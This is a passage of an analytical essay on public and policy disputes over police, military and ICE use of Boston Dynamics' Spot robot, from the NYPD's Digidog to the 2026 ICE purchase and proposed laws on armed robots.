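Critics objected to several things. Kallos saw the robot as part of the "militarization of the police". Scottish Financial News' *And finally… RoboCop*, which summarizes a New York Times report, quotes him as saying the city needed more officers on the beat building relationships with residents, and that the department was trying to replace them with robots. Ocasio-Cortez worried about surveillance and spending. Others objected mainly to where the police took the robot. In Scientific American's *The NYPD's Robot Dog Was a Really Bad Idea* (2021), David Gunkel, a communication professor at Northern Illinois University, said bringing it into public housing worsened a "very big power imbalance" between officers and residents. He also thought the timing was bad because people were already questioning police budgets and the treatment of minorities.

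John Miller, the NYPD's deputy commissioner for intelligence and counterterrorism, defended the trial. He said the robot kept officers out of harm's way and was cheaper and more advanced than the department's existing robots. Scottish Financial News also reported his point that the robot had delivered food to hostages during a home invasion. Fortune (2021) reported that he told the New York Times the robot had become a "target" because people had "figured out the catchphrases and the language to somehow make this evil". He considered it improper to use the robot in arguments about race and surveillance.

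Miller's point about safety was well founded. On the Bronx call, the robot did useful work that would otherwise have put an officer at risk. The idea was not new either. FOX 5 NY's *NYPD to dump robotic police dog following backlash* reports the NYPD's statement that it had used robots in hostage and hazardous-material incidents for more than forty years. But six deployments are too few to show how much safer Digidog made anyone, and on at least one of them it did nothing.

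He dealt less well with the other objections. A lower price would be a reason to choose the robot over its predecessors, but Ocasio-Cortez wanted the money spent on something other than policing. It also doesn't seem improper to raise race when police bring new equipment into minority neighborhoods. The department apparently took the complaint seriously in the end. CBS New York's *NYPD Ends Contract With 'Digidog' Early After Public Backlash* reports that an official attributed the early cancellation to criticism about militarization and the policing of low-income communities.

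Gunkel's explanation is the most useful because it covers why people reacted so differently to the same machine. A few years earlier, viewers had felt sorry for "poor Spot" when they watched the company's engineers kick it. Gunkel predicted that New Yorkers would have reacted very differently if police had first used Digidog to rescue someone from a fire or dispose of a bomb. If he is right, the robot's appearance was only part of the problem, and the department could have avoided some of the backlash by choosing its first public uses more carefully. It would still have had to answer the complaints about money and surveillance.

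### What the company said, and Playter's silence

Boston Dynamics kept defending police use of Spot after it lost the contract. A spokesperson told Scientific American that Spot could help police with the dangerous work they often face, "such as inspecting a bomb", and even with "deescalating a potentially dangerous situation". In a news story that the blog BarkGrowlBite (2021) reposted in August 2021, the company said it had learned from New York and was trying to explain better what Spot could and could not do. Perry said in the story that the technology was hard to describe accurately to people with no personal experience of it.

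Better explanations might have eased some of the fear, but they would have done little to persuade critics such as Kallos and Hoylman, who understood that officers were steering a robot with a camera and still did not want the police to use it.

Perry and unnamed representatives spoke for the company in both disputes. Playter does not appear to have commented on either at the time. His *60 Minutes* remark about the rogue robot story aired between the paintball event and the Kips Bay call, but it concerned reactions to the company's videos, so it does not show what he thought of MSCHF or the NYPD. The Conversation presents the remark more broadly, as his dismissal of negative public reactions to Spot.

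The Conversation's writers had studied 88,970 tweets about Spot from 2007 to 2020, before either dispute. They found recurring suspicion about the robot's purpose. Some of it drew on the Terminator films, which fits Playter's theory that fiction has taught people to fear robots, but people also mentioned the company's real links to the military. Twitter users are not a representative sample of the public, so the study cannot show how common these worries were.

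The two disputes complicate Playter's later argument that the industry should ban armed robots to protect public trust. Boston Dynamics suffered some bad publicity when MSCHF put a gun on its Spot, but it lost the NYPD contract even though the department obeyed the weapons ban. A ban may still be necessary for trust, since an armed Digidog would surely have caused a bigger outcry. But it was not enough in New York, where people objected to who was using the robot, where, and at what cost. Kallos had proposed a bill to stop the NYPD from using "weaponized" robots, but WBGO noted that even this would have left the department free to use Digidog.

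### Digidog returns

On 11 April 2023, about two years after the Kips Bay call, Mayor Eric Adams and Police Commissioner Keechant Sewell announced in Times Square that Digidog was coming back. Sewell promised that the introduction of the department's new devices would be "transparent, consistent" and done in close collaboration with the public, according to Fortune (2023). The police would use the robots for bomb threats and hostage situations, and would not arm them.

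This time the city bought the robots instead of leasing them, and Adams called the purchase "an investment in our public safety". Max, in *NYPD's high-tech robots are creeping out New Yorkers*, put the price of two Digidogs at $750,000, or $375,000 each, about five times what MSCHF had paid for its Spot. The difference may reflect extra equipment and support, but Max does not break down the figure. The higher price makes it harder to repeat Miller's old argument that the robot was cheap.

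The objections had hardly changed. Max found New Yorkers who wanted the money spent on libraries, housing and schools. Loc Amadeus, a Black preacher from the Bronx, feared for his privacy and thought sending robots into neighborhoods could further erode trust between police and people of color. Albert Fox Cahn of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy group, promised lawsuits.

Nothing in the announcement suggests that the department had won over its critics since 2021. The clearest difference was the mayor's attitude. De Blasio had been glad to see the robot go, while Adams said officials were searching the world for more devices like it.

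## Which police and military uses does the company accept, and does the line hold?

Boston Dynamics sells Spot to police forces and armies for work that would otherwise put a person in danger, and forbids them to harm or intimidate anyone with it. No public report shows a police or military customer arming a Spot. The company has had more trouble with the rule against intimidation. Its sale to ICE in 2026 also raised the question of when it should refuse a customer that doesn't want to arm the robot.

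### The accepted uses

In its blog post about the 2022 pledge, Boston Dynamics lists the public safety work it has in mind: detecting hazardous gas, inspecting unexploded ordnance, investigating suspicious packages, search and rescue, exploring underground or confined spaces, and checking buildings for damage after fires and disasters. It especially recommends Spot for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats.

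Most of these dangers come from gases, bombs and unstable buildings rather than from people, whom a robot could intimidate. The list leaves out standoffs with armed suspects, although police regularly use Spot in them and the company accepts this use in its FAQ.

Boston Dynamics makes armies the same offer as police and fire departments. It says it is committed to partnering with "military or government agencies charged with keeping the public safe", and it describes no military version of Spot and no looser rules for soldiers. Kelly (2025), in *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing*, names the Dutch defense ministry as a customer, and procurement documents cited in FedScoop's *ICE plans for robodogs met with concern by privacy experts* show that the US Department of Defense has also acquired Spots. Inspecting unexploded shells clearly fits the company's list of accepted uses,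 but it is less clear whether scouting for troops in combat does.

### Combat training at Saint-Cyr

That problem came up in France in April 2021, when The Verge reported that trainee officers at Saint-Cyr, the French army's academy, had taken a Spot into mock battles. Drawing on the newspaper Ouest-France, it said the trainees had spent two days running scenarios, such as seizing a crossroads and fighting in a town, with and without robots. The robots slowed them down, but one trainee said he had "died" in the town without a robot and survived when a robot scouted ahead. Spot also ran out of battery during an exercise, and someone had to carry the robot.

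Michael Perry, a Boston Dynamics vice president, told The Verge that the company had not known about the exercise in advance. Shark Robotics, a European distributor, had supplied the robot. Perry thought it was valid for armies to use robots to keep people out of harm's way, but said the company needed to understand such front-line use better before it could tell whether anyone was using Spot to harm people.

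His hesitation was reasonable. The robot was apparently unarmed, and it protected the soldiers behind it. But scouting during an attack on a crossroads also helps soldiers find people to shoot. Boston Dynamics doesn't treat police scouting as enabling a weapon. If it treats military scouting the same way, its ban allows quite a lot of help with killing, though Perry did not commit the company to that position.

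### Standoffs and suspicious packages

By November 2025, more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams in the United States and Canada used Spot, according to figures the company gave Kelly. About 2,000 Spots were in operation worldwide, so even if every team had two, police would have had only about 6% of them. Brendan Schulman, the company's vice president of policy, said that law enforcement interest had surged over the previous two years. Houston had three Spots. The Massachusetts State Police had two, which cost about $250,000 each with add-ons.

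A 2024 deployment in Hyannis, Massachusetts, is a better argument for police use than any of the company's lists. A man took his mother hostage at knifepoint and fired at officers. State police sent in a Spot named Roscoe to corner him. He shot the robot, and he might well have shot an officer if one had gone in first. Officers then used tear gas and arrested him. In a talk on its website, Boston Dynamics describes the damage, which included a broken camera, as repairable. The company put Roscoe in the museum at its headquarters and gave the police a replacement called Roscoe Junior.

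The same incident shows why intimidation is hard to define. John Ragosa, the trooper who operated the robot, told Kelly that it "did its job" and that the suspect was "stunned, thinking 'What is this dog?'" Police presumably sent Roscoe to locate the man and block his way, not to scare him, but his shock seems to have helped, and Ragosa mentioned it as part of the robot's success. Boston Dynamics later put Roscoe in its museum, though it had refused to sell Spot for a jump scare in a haunted house. Most people would probably agree with both decisions, but it is hard to justify both with a rule that simply forbids intimidation.

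Suspicious packages raise no such difficulty. In a Boston Dynamics article about public safety customers, a speaker named Ray discusses a backpack left in a subway car. He says that five years earlier a department needed 30 minutes to an hour to get a tracked or wheeled robot into place, and that Spot can be there in three minutes. This is a seller's estimate, but the advantage is plausible because stations have stairs, which older robots often struggle with. Robin Murphy, a robotics researcher at Texas A&M University, agreed in Kelly's report that four legs make Spot much more agile than tracks or wheels would, but questioned whether the extra mobility is worth the cost and complexity. She also said that not every department is equipped to own such a robot.

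### Temperature checks in Honolulu

Honolulu police used their Spot on people who were not suspected of anything. The Associated Press reported in July 2021 that the department had spent about $150,000 of federal pandemic relief money on the robot and used it at a government-run tent camp for homeless people. Spot scanned residents' temperatures and let officers interview people with COVID-19 from a distance. The Next Web's *ICE plans to buy Boston Dynamics robot dogs without running a competition* (2026) cites the deployment as part of police departments' mixed record with Spot.

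A police lieutenant told the Associated Press that the robot protected officers, shelter staff and residents. That was a fair point before most people had been vaccinated. Jongwook Kim, legal director of the ACLU of Hawaii, objected that people considered this treatment acceptable only because the residents were homeless.

Honolulu's use of Spot passes the company's test because infection was a real danger and nobody has shown that the police meant to intimidate the residents. But the test doesn't require customers to consider less demeaning alternatives, and a thermometer on a pole might have worked as well. People who depend on a camp for shelter also can't easily refuse a police robot, so Kim's objection holds even if every officer meant well.

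### Seattle's bomb squad

Seattle police unveiled a Spot in November 2026 for bomb disposal, the least controversial police use. The operator can be up to a mile away, according to KIRO 7's *Seattle Police unveil new 4-legged robot for arson, bomb investigations* (2026). The robot can open a door, pick up a suspicious device with its arm and put it in a safe container. It weighs less than 100 pounds and fits in a pickup truck. Some of the squad's older robots are nearly 20 years old.

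The controversy over the Seattle police's Spot is about money and openness. The robot cost more than $362,000, according to city records cited in Focal News' *Seattle Police's $360K Robot Dog Raises Questions About Spending and Surveillance* (2026). It was part of a $1.2 million equipment package that also included a patrol boat, and a federal port security grant covered 75% of the total. The department already wants a second Spot but has not said how often it uses the first, why it needs another or how it would pay for it.

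The police account of the approval is also misleading. KIRO 7 relays the department's statement that the city council approved the grant funding after a review of privacy and security concerns. But Focal News reports that the council voted on 14 April without discussing the robot, three days before the city's technology department finished its surveillance review. The reviewers found that Spot could collect personally identifiable data, but concluded that a 2023 police policy already covered its surveillance capabilities.

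Focal News also points out that the squad rarely meets real explosives. Reports of explosions and bomb threats fell from 73 to 53 over the first ten months of the year, and neither of the two "critical" threats involved a bomb. The squad can't know that a package is harmless until someone or something has examined it, so this objection is weaker than it looks. The low number of reports is a better argument against a second robot, since 53 in ten months is about one every six days.

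TechSpot's *Seattle police bomb squad buys $360,000 Spot robot dog* (2026) reports that Seattle police also said Spot can't be equipped with weapons. Taken literally, this is wrong, because MSCHF showed in 2021 that it can be. The police may have meant that their contract forbids it, but a contract protects residents only as long as the department obeys it.

### The sale to ICE

On 27 August 2026, six months after Playter left, ICE announced in a procurement forecast that it planned to spend $1 million to $2 million on Spots. It wanted robots that could inspect dangerous or cramped places and help officers judge the risks there, according to The Next Web, and did not intend to invite competing bids. ICE did not explain why the contract would be carried out at Fort Benning, an Army base in Georgia.

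Caldwell (2026), in *ICE explores purchasing robot dogs in enforcement tech push*, reports that the forecast came while ICE was trying to increase arrests and deportations and facing questions over its use of force. ICE was also planning to spend as much as $20 million on gloves that give electric shocks.

ICE placed its order on 25 September. Wriston and Chapin (2026), in *ICE buys $1.3 million in robot dogs from Connecticut company*, found a $1,304,296 contract with RADeCO, a Boston Dynamics distributor that sells a modified Spot called Cerberus for bomb disposal and for detecting chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. The order was for four robots, or about $326,000 each (International Business Times, *Hundreds of Boston Dynamics Workers Petition to Halt $1.3 Million Spot Robot*, 2026). Seattle paid a similar price for its own RADeCO Spot, so ICE seems to have bought the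 sort of machine a bomb squad would want.

Other evidence supports the official purpose. Four days after the order, Terpstra (2026) reported in *New records detail ICE's plan for four-legged robots named 'Spot'* that ICE would use the robots to search hazardous places such as tunnels at the Southwest border. ICE said the main user would be Homeland Security Investigations, its criminal investigation arm, and not the branch that detains and deports immigrants. Berkemeyer relays that a senior Homeland Security official told NBC News the robots would not make arrests. Smuggling tunnels are dangerous and cramped, and the company recommends sending a robot into such places first.

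But ICE has given critics some reason for doubt. The contract names the Office of Firearms and Tactical Programs as the recipient, rather than either of those branches, and Wriston and Chapin could not establish why a tactical office needed the full detection package. When FedScoop asked about the robots, an ICE spokesperson said that the agency constantly assesses what officers need "to safely arrest and remove criminal illegal aliens from our country". That may have been a stock sentence about ICE equipment in general, but it fits poorly with a purchase supposedly unrelated to deportation.

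#### The company's answer

Boston Dynamics responded to the August forecast with a statement that WHDH (2026) published in full. The company said it sells to many government agencies, repeated its list of uses almost word for word, and stressed that "any attempted weaponization" was strictly prohibited. A spokesperson later told reporters it was false to suggest the robots would support immigrant detentions or deportations.

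The company cannot guarantee the second claim. Spot's terms do not forbid customers from using the robot in a lawful immigration arrest. ICE could send a Spot into a house to check whether anyone inside was armed before officers detained the family. If the officers acted lawfully and did not intend the robot to frighten anyone, this would be much like police using Spot at a barricade, which the company accepts. The public therefore has to rely on ICE's description of its own plans.

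Nearly 300 of the company's roughly 1,500 employees signed a petition against the sale in early September, about half of them anonymously. According to International Business Times, they objected to helping an agency that "brutalizes civilians", including some of their own colleagues. Amanda McMaster, then the interim chief executive, replied that customers had to obey the ban on weapons, harm and intimidation. She asked employees to accept the decision even if they disagreed.

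Employee pressure may have worked in another case. Semafor reported that Boston Dynamics backed out of selling Spots to a police equipment supplier after employees protested the idea of attaching flash-bang grenades to the robots. Former employees said staff feared that police would use the robots to control protests. The company confirmed that the sale had not gone through, but said this was because the deal risked "undermining our anti-weaponization pledge".

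That decision is the clearest sign that the company takes its weapons ban seriously, because it gave up a sale over a device designed to stun people rather than kill them. It was also easier to justify than canceling the ICE order would have been, because a grenade on a robot breaks the rule whoever the customer is. ICE ordered cameras, sensors and an arm, and the employees objected to the customer. For such cases, Boston Dynamics promises not to partner with people who want to use its robots to violate privacy or civil rights laws. But it hasn't explained publicly how it applied this principle to ICE, and McMaster's reported answer was about weapons, harm and intimidation.

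#### The missing policy

Spot's terms require US police and public safety customers to publish a use policy before their first robot arrives. *ICE plans to buy robot dogs made in Mass*, a WBUR story carried by NHPR, drew attention to this requirement in ICE's case. ICE's order with the distributor RADeCO ran until 24 November, so if RADeCO delivered on time, the policy should already be public. Press coverage of the purchase mentions no published ICE policy, so it is unclear whether the agency has complied. The reported details also don't show whether the order repeats Boston Dynamics' terms.

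Privacy advocates raised several questions with FedScoop that a policy could settle, including how long ICE would keep the robots' data and whether it would use facial recognition. Boston Dynamics said the four robot dogs guarding World Cup sites in 2026 had no facial recognition, but that doesn't show what ICE might do with footage from its own robots.

Patrick Eddington, a homeland security specialist at the libertarian Cato Institute, doubted that the company's rules would help anyone during an abuse. He imagined ICE agents using Spots to corral migrants they were chasing. He told FedScoop that the immediate checks would be the operator and the network settings the government had chosen, "not a vendor override", and that lawsuits, oversight and public pressure would come later. He is right that the rules would not help during the abuse, and even afterward Boston Dynamics would have to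 learn of it before it could disable the robot. The company did not answer WBUR's questions about what it does when a customer breaks its rules.

Some opponents overstate what the robots can do. *Boston Dynamics, Pull the Plug*, a petition asking Massachusetts to cancel a $25 million tax credit for the company, warns that they can knock down doors and attack people with "toxic irritants". Spot opens doors by the handle, and spraying people with an irritant would break the contract. But a ban by one manufacturer does little to limit ICE, which has other suppliers. Kelly reports that the agency recently spent about $78,000 on a robot from the Canadian firm Icor that does work similar to Spot's and also deploys smoke bombs.

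### Laws on armed robots

Civil liberties groups generally support the company's weapons ban but don't think a contract is enough. Beryl Lipton, a researcher at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Kelly that "you can't really rely on the goodwill of a particular company". She compared robots to guns, which are regulated no matter who makes them. Lipton wants state and ideally federal laws, public disclosure and a role for city councils. She also dislikes the name "robot dog" because it makes people feel affection for police equipment.

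Ryan Calo worries that too many robots will dehumanize police in the eyes of the public, which could happen even if every customer obeyed the contract. He argues that policing depends on community ties, and a department that keeps sending machines gives residents fewer chances to deal with an officer. This objection is strong for routine patrols but weak for bomb disposal, where officers have little reason to talk with residents. Calo seems to accept this distinction, since he told Kelly that he supports robots in situations "specified in writing in advance". Boston Dynamics demands less than that, because a department can satisfy the company's contract with a vague policy.

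TechCrunch reported in September 2023 that Massachusetts legislators Michael Moore and Lindsay Sabadosa had introduced a bill to ban the manufacture, sale and use of armed robots. Boston Dynamics, which is based in the state, supported the bill, as did the ACLU of Massachusetts. It included the exemptions for the military and bomb squads that Playter endorsed, and it required police to get a warrant before sending a robot anywhere an officer would need one to enter. The bill did not pass in that session, and there is no sign that Massachusetts has enacted it since.

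The bill would have met part of Lipton's demand, because it applied to every manufacturer's robots and covered searches as well as weapons. It would probably have made little difference to ICE, which did not order armed robots, and states have little power to regulate a federal agency. Only Congress or the Department of Homeland Security could set binding limits on how ICE uses Spot. The law Playter asked Congress for in 2023 dealt only with weapons.
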